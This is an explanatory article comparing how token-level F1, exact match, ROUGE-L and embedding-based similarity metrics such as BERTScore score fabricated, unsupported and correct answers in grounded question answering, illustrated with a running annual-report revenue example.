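# Metrics for hallucination in grounded question answering: token-level F1, semantic similarity and execution match compared

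## What counts as a hallucination when the answer should come from a given source?

In grounded question answering, a language model must answer a question using only the material it is given, called the *source*. For example, an analyst may give the model an annual report and ask about a single figure in it, or a company's support bot may answer customers from the company's own policy pages. A *hallucination* in this setting is content in the answer that the source does not support, even if it is true. The most serious kind is a *fabricated answer*, which is a specific name, date or figure that the model made up.

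Researchers usually test models on this task by writing a *reference answer* to each question and comparing the model's response with it. Three types of automatic metric are common. Token-level F1 measures how many words the two answers share, semantic similarity estimates how close they are in meaning, and execution match runs the model's database query and compares the result with that of a reference query. To judge these metrics, we first need to know which answers should fail, and researchers have used different criteria for that.

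### Three forms of the task

In the most familiar form of grounded question answering, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks passages from a large collection and places them in the model's prompt with the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, built a test of this kind from Greek Wikipedia. Each of its 4,946 questions comes with 8 to 40 passages, including distractors that rank highly in a search but do not contain the answer. For a quarter of the questions, no passage contains the answer. The correct response is then an *abstention*, a statement that the answer is not in the source or not known.

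A second form skips the search and puts a whole long document in the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a grounding test of this kind. Its documents are up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and every prompt tells the model to answer from the document alone. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two forms. Retrieval takes less computation and is good at finding single facts, but it fails when the search misses the right passage. Including the whole document lets the model compare distant sections, but it takes more computation, and models are known to be worse at using facts in the middle of the text.

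The source can also be a table or a database. The model may read the table as text, or it may write a database query in SQL or a short Python program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that most table question answering tests expect a few words or numbers, while real users often want several sentences of analysis.

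A system's accuracy can depend heavily on whether it reads the source or queries it. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) presented the same facts once as tidy tables and once with some columns rewritten as free text. A pipeline that wrote SQL answered 69.1% of questions correctly on the tidy tables and 38.7% on the rewritten ones. GPT-4o, reading the tables directly, scored 45.4% and 41.9%. The kind of error can differ too, since a faulty query can return a real number from the wrong row, while a model that writes freely can produce a number that is in no row.

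A source may not contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a source as sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the source gives only "Paris", the source is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the source also mentions that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. A correct answer is weak evidence that the source supports it, because the leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the source was insufficient. They still got many such questions right after the researchers removed those the models could answer without a source.

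### Correct and supported

A response is *correct* if it answers the question and is true. It is *supported*, or *faithful*, if the source states it or a reader can infer it from the source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for support. A statement s passes if a reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the relevant part of the source.

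The test used by Rashkin and colleagues allows inference. A passage with George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the passage never gives his age. The test also allows arithmetic over several facts and applies to tables as well as prose. A fragment such as "$24 million" has to be read with its question before anyone can test it. The test deliberately leaves out whether the statement is true and whether the source is reliable.

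Because the two properties are independent, there are four combinations. Suppose the question is where the 2024 Summer Olympics took place.

- The source has them in Paris and the model answers "Paris". The answer is correct and supported.
- The source has them on Mars and the model answers "Paris". The answer is correct but unsupported.
- The source has them on Mars and the model answers "On Mars". The answer is supported but incorrect.
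- The model answers "Cape Town" from either source. The answer is neither correct nor supported.

The Martian document comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). *HalluLens* classes "Paris" as a hallucination there because it contradicts the source, and argues for this reason that hallucination and factual error should be kept separate. Checking a grounded answer for hallucination requires only the source, while checking for factual error requires a reliable reference for facts about the world.

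Supported but incorrect answers occur when a source is outdated or mistaken. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a subtler example in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. Asked when Orwell wrote the novel *1984*, a model answers 1949, which the document gives as the year of publication, but he wrote it in 1948. Ma and colleagues treat this as relying too heavily on the document. A strict reader could object that "published in 1949" doesn't support "written in 1949", so the answer is unsupported as well as incorrect. Whether the answer counts as supported depends on how much inference the reader allows.

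The most common true but unsupported statement is an added detail that the source doesn't mention. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked where the band One Direction are from. It answered London, which the passages it was given supported, and then added Mullingar, an Irish town, which was also true but had no support in the passages.

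A true statement can count as a hallucination if the source does not support it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that such additions can supply helpful background, but notes that most researchers treat them with caution because they cannot be checked against the source. The case for strictness is clearest in commercial use. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so a model's memory of some other plan is unreliable even when it happens to match, and only the company's document can settle the question. The paper therefore treats any claim without support in the source as unfaithful, even if it is true.

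Other tests are more lenient. The grading prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) has the judge mark common knowledge as supported, and Cheng and colleagues accept claims that "do not require grounding". A remark that Brazil is in South America would pass under *WinSyn*'s rule and fail under that of Yu and colleagues. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition shapes what a test measures.

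Papers also define *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination differently. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither confirms nor contradicts it. Bang and colleagues also count statements that the input merely fails to support as intrinsic, and they define extrinsic hallucination in terms of consistency with the model's training data.

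"Faithful" has a second meaning. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document influenced the answer. If a model answers from its training that Berlin is Germany's capital and then looks for a document to cite, the citation is not faithful by this definition, even if the document supports the answer. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Such an answer still counts as supported in the ordinary sense, since a reader can find it in the source.

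### False acceptance and false rejection

A metric can go wrong in two directions. In a *false acceptance* it passes an answer that is wrong or unsupported. In a *false rejection* it fails an answer that is right and supported. To measure such errors, researchers compare the metric's verdicts with those of people, and they usually report two ratios. For a detector that flags hallucinations these are:

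- **Precision** = hallucinated answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged
- **Recall** = hallucinated answers flagged ÷ all hallucinated answers

High precision means few false alarms, and high recall means few misses. On a set of 408 responses, Yu and colleagues' detector reached a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718. A commercial detector from Vectara had a precision of 1.000 and a recall of 0.269, so it never flagged a good answer but missed almost three quarters of the bad ones.

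Both ratios depend on which class of answer the researchers call "positive", and papers differ on this. Yu and colleagues count a hallucination as a positive, so a false positive is a good answer that the detector flagged (a false rejection). Cheng and colleagues count a fully grounded response as a positive, so a false positive is a hallucinated response that was accepted as grounded (a false acceptance). *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* likewise uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that a metric marked as right. A reader who assumes the term means the same thing in every paper can easily mistake one error for its opposite.

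The choice can also make the same judge look excellent or poor. Cheng and colleagues compared several LLM judges, language models that grade another model's answers, with human ratings of 320 responses. Their percentages imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded and 68 as not grounded. They also imply the following counts for two of the judges, which used slightly different grading prompts.

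| Judge | Grounded, accepted | Grounded, rejected (false rejection) | Not grounded, accepted (false acceptance) | Not grounded, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 249 | 3 | 58 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 69 | 22 | 46 |

With "grounded" as the positive class, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 81.1%. With "not grounded" as the positive class, its recall is 14.7%, because it caught only 10 of the 68 bad responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro still had the higher overall accuracy, agreeing with people on 80.9% of responses compared with 71.6% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 caught more than four times as many bad ones. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness whenever good answers far outnumber bad ones. Ma and colleagues, whose data had 86.9% correct answers, emphasized how well a model finds the incorrect sentences, because a grader that approved everything would otherwise score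 well.

### The running example

Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue in a sentence and again in a table.

| Year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $18 million |
| 2023 | $20 million |
| 2024 | $24 million |

The question is "What was revenue in 2024?" and the reference answer is "$24 million". The report gives no reasons for the growth. Here are six responses and what a careful human reader who has the report concludes about each.

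| | Response | Correct? | Supported? | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "$24 million" | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| B | "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million" | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| C | "$42 million" | No | No | Reject: fabricated answer |
| D | "$24 million, driven by sales in Brazil" | Yes, on the figure | Only in part | Reject as it stands: unsupported addition |
| E | "24,000,000 dollars" | Yes | Yes | Accept |
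| F | "The report does not say" | No | No | Reject: mistaken abstention |

A, B and E are the same answer in three forms, so a metric that scores them differently is measuring wording or notation. C swaps two digits and gives $42 million, a figure that appears nowhere in the report. A reader cannot know whether the model misread the report or invented the number, but anyone who relied on it would be off by $18 million.

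D is harder to judge because it makes two claims, one about the amount and one about its cause, and only the first has any support. *Orbit AI* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a response adds unsupported claims to the expected answer. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, a single unsupported claim flags the whole response, whereas *WinSyn*'s prompt tells the judge to average over claims, so D would keep part of its credit. The strict rule fits the definition of hallucination better, since the remark about Brazil is a hallucination even if Brazilian sales did drive the growth. However, D does answer the question, unlike C.

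F gives no false figure, but it fails because the report does contain the answer. Researchers classify such responses differently. *Orbit AI* allows that a response can be faithful but incorrect when it acknowledges missing evidence and leaves an answerable question unanswered. Joren and colleagues separate abstentions from both correct answers and "hallucinations", their word for any wrong answer. Read literally, F also makes a false claim about the report, which is why the table lists it as unsupported. Still, F is a lesser fault than C, because it leaves the person who asked without a figure rather than with a wrong one. If the report had ended with 2023, F would have been the right response, and "$24 million" would have been a hallucination even if it was true.

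## How does token-level F1 score a fabricated answer?

Token-level F1 scores a response by the words it shares with the reference answer. Many tests adopted the metric from SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), which has 107,785 questions about Wikipedia passages. Every reference answer in SQuAD is a stretch of text from the passage, and systems answered by selecting such a stretch. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) scored one person's answers against those of others in *SQuAD*, and only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person chose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". F1 gives partial credit in such cases, and people scored 86.8 out of 100 on it.

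Partial credit made sense when systems could only copy their answers from the passage. If a copied answer shared words with the reference, the two probably overlapped in the passage, so the system had probably found the right part of it. Such a system could pick the wrong figure but could not make one up. Today's language models write their answers freely, so an answer with a made-up figure can also share words with the reference and earn partial credit.

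### The scoring procedure

The *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* compares a response with a reference answer as follows.

1. It changes both texts to lower case.
2. It deletes punctuation, including dollar signs, commas, decimal points and hyphens, and leaves no space behind.
3. It removes the words "a", "an" and "the" and any extra spaces.
4. It splits each text at the spaces. The resulting *tokens* are whole words or numbers, unlike the word pieces that language models process.
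5. It counts the tokens that the two texts share, in any order. A repeated token counts only as often as it occurs in both.
6. It calculates F1. If a question has several reference answers, it repeats the procedure for each and keeps the highest score.

F1 combines two ratios. Precision is the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the response. (These ratios count words within one answer, whereas the precision and recall of a hallucination detector count whole answers.) F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). With s shared tokens, r tokens in the response and g in the reference, precision is s/r and recall is s/g, and the expression simplifies to 2s/(r + g). In words:

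**F1 = 2 × shared tokens ÷ (response length + reference length)**

In the running example the reference answer "$24 million" becomes two tokens, "24" and "million". The six responses score as follows.

| | Response after clean-up | Shared tokens | F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 million | 2 | 4 ÷ (2 + 2) = 1 | Accept |
| B | revenue in 2024 was 24 million | 2 | 4 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.5 | Accept |
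| C | 42 million | 1 | 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5 | Reject |
| D | 24 million driven by sales in brazil | 2 | 4 ÷ (7 + 2) = 0.44 | Reject |
| E | 24000000 dollars | 0 | 0 | Accept |
| F | report does not say | 0 | 0 | Reject |

C, the fabricated figure, scores 0.5 because it shares the word "million" with the reference answer. The size of the error makes no difference, since "$900 million" would also score 0.5. "$20 million", the real figure for 2023, would score the same, so F1 can't distinguish an invented number from one that the model copied from the wrong row.

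C scores the same as B, a correct full sentence, and higher than E, which gives the right amount in another notation. It also scores higher than F, an abstention that misleads nobody about the amount. Using F1 to reach a verdict requires a pass mark, and no pass mark works here. B and C both pass at any mark up to 0.5 and both fail above it. E passes only if the mark is zero, which lets every answer pass.

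The average over a whole test can also hide fabrication. Suppose every reference answer has the form "$24 million". A model that made up the number each time but kept the word "million" would average about 0.5. So would a model that answered half the questions exactly right and abstained on the rest.

### Errors that the clean-up hides

The script deletes decimal points, so the response "$2.4 million" becomes "24 million" and scores 1 on the running example, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. It also deletes minus signs typed as hyphens, so a loss of "-$3 million" matches a profit of "$3 million". Percent and dollar signs are deleted too, which makes "24%" and "$24" identical.

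The clean-up can also lower a good answer's score. The script removes the dollar sign as punctuation but not € or £. If the company reported in euros and the reference were "€24 million", the response "24 million" would share only one token with it and score 0.5.

Extra reference answers solve some of these problems. SQuAD includes at least two additional answers for each question in the parts of the dataset used for testing. If the running example had "24,000,000 dollars" as a second reference, E would score 1 and C would stay at 0.5. Adding the full sentence "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million" would raise B to 1, but it would also raise the score of a fabricated sentence. "Revenue in 2024 was $42 million" scores 0.25 against the short reference and 0.83 against the long one, because it shares five of six tokens with the long one.

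### How the length of the reference changes the penalty

The fabricated sentence is a case of a general rule. Take a reference of n tokens and a response of the same length with one wrong token. They share n − 1 tokens, so

F1 = 2(n − 1) ÷ 2n = 1 − 1/n.

One wrong token therefore lowers the score by 1/n, however important that token is. One of SQuAD's sample answers is the date "19 October 1512". A response with the right day and month but an invented year scores 2/3. A wrong token always reduces the score to 0 only when the reference is a single token. If the question had asked for revenue "in millions of dollars" and the reference were "24", the response "42" would have scored 0.

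Additions follow another formula. If a response contains the complete n-token reference and k further tokens, it has n + k tokens in all, and

F1 = 2n ÷ (2n + k).

When an answer adds tokens to the correct one, token-level F1 depends only on how many it adds. B adds four harmless words to "24 million" and scores 0.5. D adds five words, including an unsupported claim, and scores 0.44 only because its addition is one word longer. Shortening D's answer to "$24 million, thanks to Brazil" would raise its score to 0.57, higher than B's. "$24 million, up 30%" would score 0.67, although the table in the report shows that revenue grew by 20%.

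Both penalties shrink as references get longer.

| Reference length (n) | F1 with one wrong token | F1 with five added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Under the two formulas, three harmless extra words lower F1 more than one invented number does if the reference has at least four tokens. Against a ten-token reference, a response with one false figure scores 0.90, while a fully correct response with three extra words scores 0.87. A developer tuning a system for F1 would therefore gain more by cutting the extra words than by correcting the false figure.

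### Variants of word matching

**Exact match** gives 1 if the response and the reference are identical after the clean-up and 0 otherwise. C no longer gets half marks, and a fabricated answer can pass only if the clean-up erases the difference, as with "$2.4 million". But exact match also rejects many good answers. Of the three in the running example, it accepts only A. A Stanford course handout gives the example of "Einstein", which gets no credit if the reference is "Albert Einstein". F1 gives that answer 0.67, but it gives a higher score, 0.8, to the wrong answer "Hans Albert Einstein", the physicist's son.

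**Token recall** is the share of the reference's tokens that appear in the response, regardless of the response's length. For chatty models, developers often use a related check that passes any response containing the reference as a continuous string. FlexRAG, a toolkit for building retrieval-augmented systems, includes code for both. The string check correctly passes B, the full sentence, and fails C, the invented figure. But nothing a model adds can lower the score, so D passes, and so would "Revenue was $18 million, $20 million or $24 million", which doesn't commit to an answer. A model could get full marks on many questions by copying out the whole source. The check also passes "Hans Albert Einstein" when the reference is "Albert Einstein", and "124 million" when the reference is "24 million" without the dollar sign.

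**ROUGE-L**, unlike token-level F1, takes word order into account. It belongs to a family of metrics that *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates precision and recall from its length. If the reference is "Spain beat Germany" and the response is "Germany beat Spain", token-level F1 is 1 because all three tokens match, even though the response reverses the result. ROUGE-L is 0.33 because the longest series in the same order is a single word. Word order makes no difference in the running example, so ROUGE-L gives all six responses the same scores as F1 if it uses the same clean-up and weights precision and recall equally.

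**The number rule in DROP** (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets F1 to 0 whenever the numbers in the response and the reference differ, whatever other words they share. Under this rule, C drops from 0.5 to 0. DROP is a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and about two thirds of its answers are numbers. It accepts numerical answers only for questions that name a unit, such as "How many yards did Brady run?", so many references are a single token anyway.

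The rule depends on what "differ" means. Read strictly, it would also fail B, because B contains the number 2024 and the reference doesn't. The file *tatqa_metric.py*, which scores a test on financial tables and text called TAT-QA, contains a looser version. This version gives a zero only if the reference contains numbers and the response shares none of them. B keeps its 0.5, but a response with a wrong number also keeps its score if another number matches. If the reference is "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million", the same sentence with $42 million keeps its score of 0.83 because the year matches. "$24 million, up 30%" also passes the check. The check doesn't apply to references without numbers, so an invented name still gets partial credit if the surname matches.

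TAT-QA's code contains this check, but it is switched off. Instead, the code scores answers that require a calculation or a count by exact match rather than F1, so a wrong result gets zero. It also multiplies each number by its scale before comparing, so 24 with the scale "million" and 24000000 with no scale become the same token. In the running example, this would correct two errors, because E would match the reference and C would no longer share the separate word "million" with it. However, the system must supply the number and its scale in a form the code can read.

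The form of an answer can greatly affect its score, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found when it added DROP to its public ranking of language models. According to its *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the problem, most models scored below 10 out of 100. One cause was the number clean-up, which was meant to make the scoring of numbers more reliable. It rewrote the reference "10" as "10.0" but missed a "10" in a response if a line break followed it, so the two didn't match and a correct answer scored 0. The test software also stopped each response at the first full stop, which cut off every decimal answer at the point, and no model got such a question right. Better models also tended to imitate the format of the prompt and write another question after their answer, and the extra words lowered their F1. These problems caused false rejections on a large scale, and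 Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking.

Here are the variants side by side. The last column uses the looser version of the number rule.

| | Human verdict | F1 and ROUGE-L | Exact match | Token recall | Contains the reference | F1 with number rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "$24 million" | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: full sentence | Accept | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C: "$42 million" | Reject | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
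| D: sales in Brazil | Reject | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |
| E: "24,000,000 dollars" | Accept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F: "The report does not say" | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match, the string check and the number rule all give C a score of zero. Only exact match also gives D a zero, and it does so because D is longer than the reference, not because the claim about Brazil is unsupported.

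### Paragraph-length answers

The formula 1 − 1/n suggests that F1 should provide very little information about answers of a paragraph or more, and an experiment supports this. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) used ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They built a system that retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote an answer from them, and it ranked first on the public leaderboard. They then submitted two entries that made no attempt to answer. One returned a random answer to another question in the training data, and the other repeated the question five times.

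The table gives their results on a scale of 0 to 100. RAG here means a specific retrieval-augmented system from 2020. Human-written answers have no test scores because the test's reference answers are secret.

| Entry | F1, validation set | F1, test set | ROUGE-L, validation set | ROUGE-L, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 17.8 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, five times | 16.6 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 16.9 |
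| RAG | 17.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 22.9 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human-written answer | 26.7 | – | 21.2 | – |

On the test set, both dummy entries, a random answer and a copy of the question, beat RAG on both metrics. The random answer is entirely off-topic, so in grounded question answering it would count as unsupported throughout. It still scores 17.1 because long English texts share many common words. SQuAD's clean-up removes "the" but leaves others, such as "of", "is" and "to". Repeating the question scores well because a good answer usually mentions the people and things that the question names.

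The F1 gap between useless and good answers is also small. On the validation set, a random answer and the longest human-written one are only 9 points apart. On SQuAD, where answers are short, random guessing scored 4.3 and people scored 86.8. The system's answers even score higher than the human ones on ROUGE-L, but when Krishna and colleagues showed volunteers a pair of answers to the same question, 68% of the ratings favored the human-written answer and 14% the system's.

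Their system also made little use of its sources. When they replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones from Wikipedia, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. One likely reason is that at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system could answer from what it had learned there. Word overlap with a reference did not reveal this problem because it is calculated without the source.

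ELI5 is hard for any reference-based metric because its questions are open-ended ("What causes traffic?") and have many good answers, whereas a question about an annual report usually has one. For both kinds of question, however, a single false figure lowers F1 less when the answer is longer. The system in the experiment wrote 187 words on average. If a reference were equally long, changing one correct figure in the response to a false one would lower F1 by about half a point out of 100.

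### Token-level F1 in 2026

Researchers still use the metric widely, though more often alongside others. *Executable Schema Contracts* (Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that answers questions from mixed collections of tables and documents. The paper's primary metrics are exact match and token-level F1, supplemented by an LLM judge that checks whether each response means the same as the reference. On BlendQA, a set of 445 multi-source questions, the system scored 29.3 by exact match, 48.9 by F1 and 70.0 by the judge. With short reference answers, much of the difference between these scores probably comes from correct responses that are worded differently, like B and E, although a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

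Exact match and F1 can also rank systems differently. On ComplexTR, a test about the timing of events, Jonnalagedda and colleagues found that the Chain-of-Knowledge method scored higher than plain retrieval on exact match (28.0 to 25.5) but lower on F1 (40.0 to 53.3).

They say they rely on word matching because it doesn't depend on a judge. Anyone who runs the same code on the same responses gets the same score, at almost no cost. An LLM judge's scores can depend on which model is used. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026), one model rated how faithful answers were to the retrieved text, and another rated 220 of the examples with the same instructions. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44. The paper also reports exact match and F1, but it measures faithfulness separately rather than treating overlap with the reference as a substitute.

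*M3Exam* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far F1 and a judge's score can diverge for current models. The benchmark has 5,150 questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant, including the images and documents that the user shared. On questions about a single session, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had an F1 of 0.56 and a judge's score of 0.29, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.26 and a judge's score of 0.61. On questions that required knowledge of the user's field, the judge's scores were even further apart, at 0.14 and 0.61, and Doubao again had the higher F1. The formulas above would produce such a reversal if one model gave short answers in the style of the reference but with wrong details, and the other gave correct answers in full sentences. The averages can't confirm that this happened. But a developer choosing between the two models by F1 would pick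 the one whose answers the judge mostly rejected. The benchmark's overall score wouldn't help them choose, because it was 0.494 for both models.

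## How does semantic similarity to the reference score a fabricated answer?

Token-level F1 gives "24,000,000 dollars" a score of 0 because it shares no word with the reference answer "$24 million". Semantic similarity metrics use a neural network to estimate how close two texts are in meaning, so a correct answer in other words can still score well. But the wrong answer "$42 million" can also score well, because it is an amount of money written in the same form and with the same characters as the reference.

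### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An *embedding model* is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, called a *vector* or *embedding*. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 such models, whose vectors contain from 384 to 4,096 numbers. Developers typically train an embedding model on pairs of texts, adjusting it until the vectors of similar texts are closer together than those of dissimilar texts.

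*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors u and v,

**cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)**

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the length |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

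The simplest metric represents each answer as one vector. Ragas' *Semantic Similarity*, a documentation page from a toolkit for testing RAG systems, describes embedding the reference and the response with the same model and using their cosine similarity as the score. In its example, the reference gives the location and height of the Eiffel Tower, and a response with only the location scores 0.815. This method is fast because a developer can embed the references once and reuse the vectors for every system under test. But a single vector has to represent the topic, wording and structure of the whole answer as well as any figure in it.

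### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed comparing the two answers token by token. Tokens here are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT gives each token its own vector, which depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then matches each token to the most similar token in the other answer. If the reference x has |x| tokens and the response y has |y| tokens, the formulas are:

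- **Recall** = (1 ÷ |x|) × the sum, over the tokens of x, of each one's highest cosine similarity to any token of y
- **Precision** = (1 ÷ |y|) × the sum, over the tokens of y, of each one's highest cosine similarity to any token of x
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are the ratios of token-level F1 with partial matches allowed, since each token contributes its similarity to its closest counterpart.

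Response C in the running example, "$42 million", shows how partial matches affect the score of a fabricated figure. The similarities below are invented for illustration, and the example ignores punctuation.

| | "24" in the reference | "million" in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "42" in the response | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| "million" in the response | 0.40 | 0.95 |

"Million" gets 0.95 rather than 1 because the token next to it differs between the two answers. The closest match for "42" is "24", at 0.85. Precision and recall are both (0.85 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.90, so F1 is also 0.90. The token-level F1 of this response was 0.5.

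The gap follows from a general rule. Suppose that a response and a reference both have n tokens, that one token is wrong but has a similarity of s to the right one, and that all the others match perfectly. The score is then

1 − (1 − s) ÷ n.

Token-level F1 is the case where s = 0. If s = 0.85, the penalty for a false figure is 0.15 ÷ n, less than a sixth of the penalty under token-level F1.

BERTScore has an option that gives more weight to tokens that are rare in the test's reference answers. This should help with figures, since "million" may appear in every reference while "24" appears in few. But even if "million" had no weight and C were scored on its figure alone, its score would still be 0.85 with these similarities.

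The correct full sentence, B, can score lower than C. Suppose "24" and "million" each have a similarity of 0.95 to their counterparts, and each added word has a similarity of 0.70 to its closest match in the reference. B, "Revenue in 2024 was $24 million", adds four words, so its precision is 0.78, its recall is 0.95 and its F1 is 0.86. D adds five words about sales in Brazil and has an F1 of 0.85. As with token-level F1, the unsupported claim lowers the score about as much as the harmless words do.

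### Models that read both answers together

A *cross-encoder* takes both answers as one input, so the network can compare "42" directly with "24" before it produces a score. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) uses this design for a metric called SAS. In one example, the question is how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the reference is "40,000" and the response is "tens of thousands". Token-level F1 is 0, SAS is 0.55, and people rated the similarity at 0.50. The design is slow because the network must process every pair from scratch.

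SAS was trained on a general collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the rating scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, on which 0.6 means that two texts are roughly equivalent but "some important information differs/missing". A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly could therefore give about 0.6 to an answer with the wrong figure. That score would be a poor measure of correctness, even though it would be a reasonable estimate of similarity.

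Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, trained a model on the decision a grader has to make, which is whether a response can replace the reference answer. They collected these judgments from people who saw the question, the passage, the reference answer and the response. To count as equivalent, a response had to convey at least the same important information and add nothing misleading or excessive. This relation is not symmetric, because a response that improves on the reference by adding a relevant detail can replace it, but the shorter reference can't replace that response.

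Their model, BEM ("BERT matching"), was trained on 9,090 of these ratings. It takes the response, the reference and the question as input. The question matters because "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who is retiring.

### Why a false answer can keep a high score

Embedding models learn largely from how people use words, and people use different numbers in similar sentences. "Revenue was $24 million" and "Revenue was $42 million" have the same topic, the same grammar and almost all the same words. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) suggest that training rewards models for capturing the similarity of whole sentences or paragraphs, so the models neglect details such as numbers.

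Deng and colleagues tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. A model passed if it placed the right answer closer to the question. Across all number formats, the models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The best result was 74.2%, for one model on numbers such as 0.8, while the models performed at chance on four-digit integers. The test compares answers with a question rather than with a reference answer, and it requires some reasoning about "over". Still, it shows that changing a number in an answer can have little effect on its embedding.

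Opitz and Michail tested whether models place "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters", and made similar comparisons for weights, volumes and times. The 24 models ranked 68% of such pairs correctly on average, and the best model reached 75%. The two models they examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike. Larger models were not clearly better. Similarity was strongly associated with shared characters, which is a problem for C because "42" and "24" contain the same two digits.

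BERTScore is more sensitive to numbers than these results might suggest, but that doesn't make it a good grader. *FinNuE* (2025) tested it on financial sentences with altered figures. In the easiest test, BERTScore ranked the numerically closest version above the farthest one 92% of the time. However, an answer about revenue is wrong whether it is off by 2% or 75%, and a metric that favors near misses gives the highest scores to the errors that are hardest to spot.

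Negation causes similar trouble, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but changes only one word. Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Of nine embedding models, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally. In a larger set of sentences whose paraphrases people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase in about 23% of cases. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 when "may be available" was changed to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants, but 0.98 for a pair with one sentence negated.

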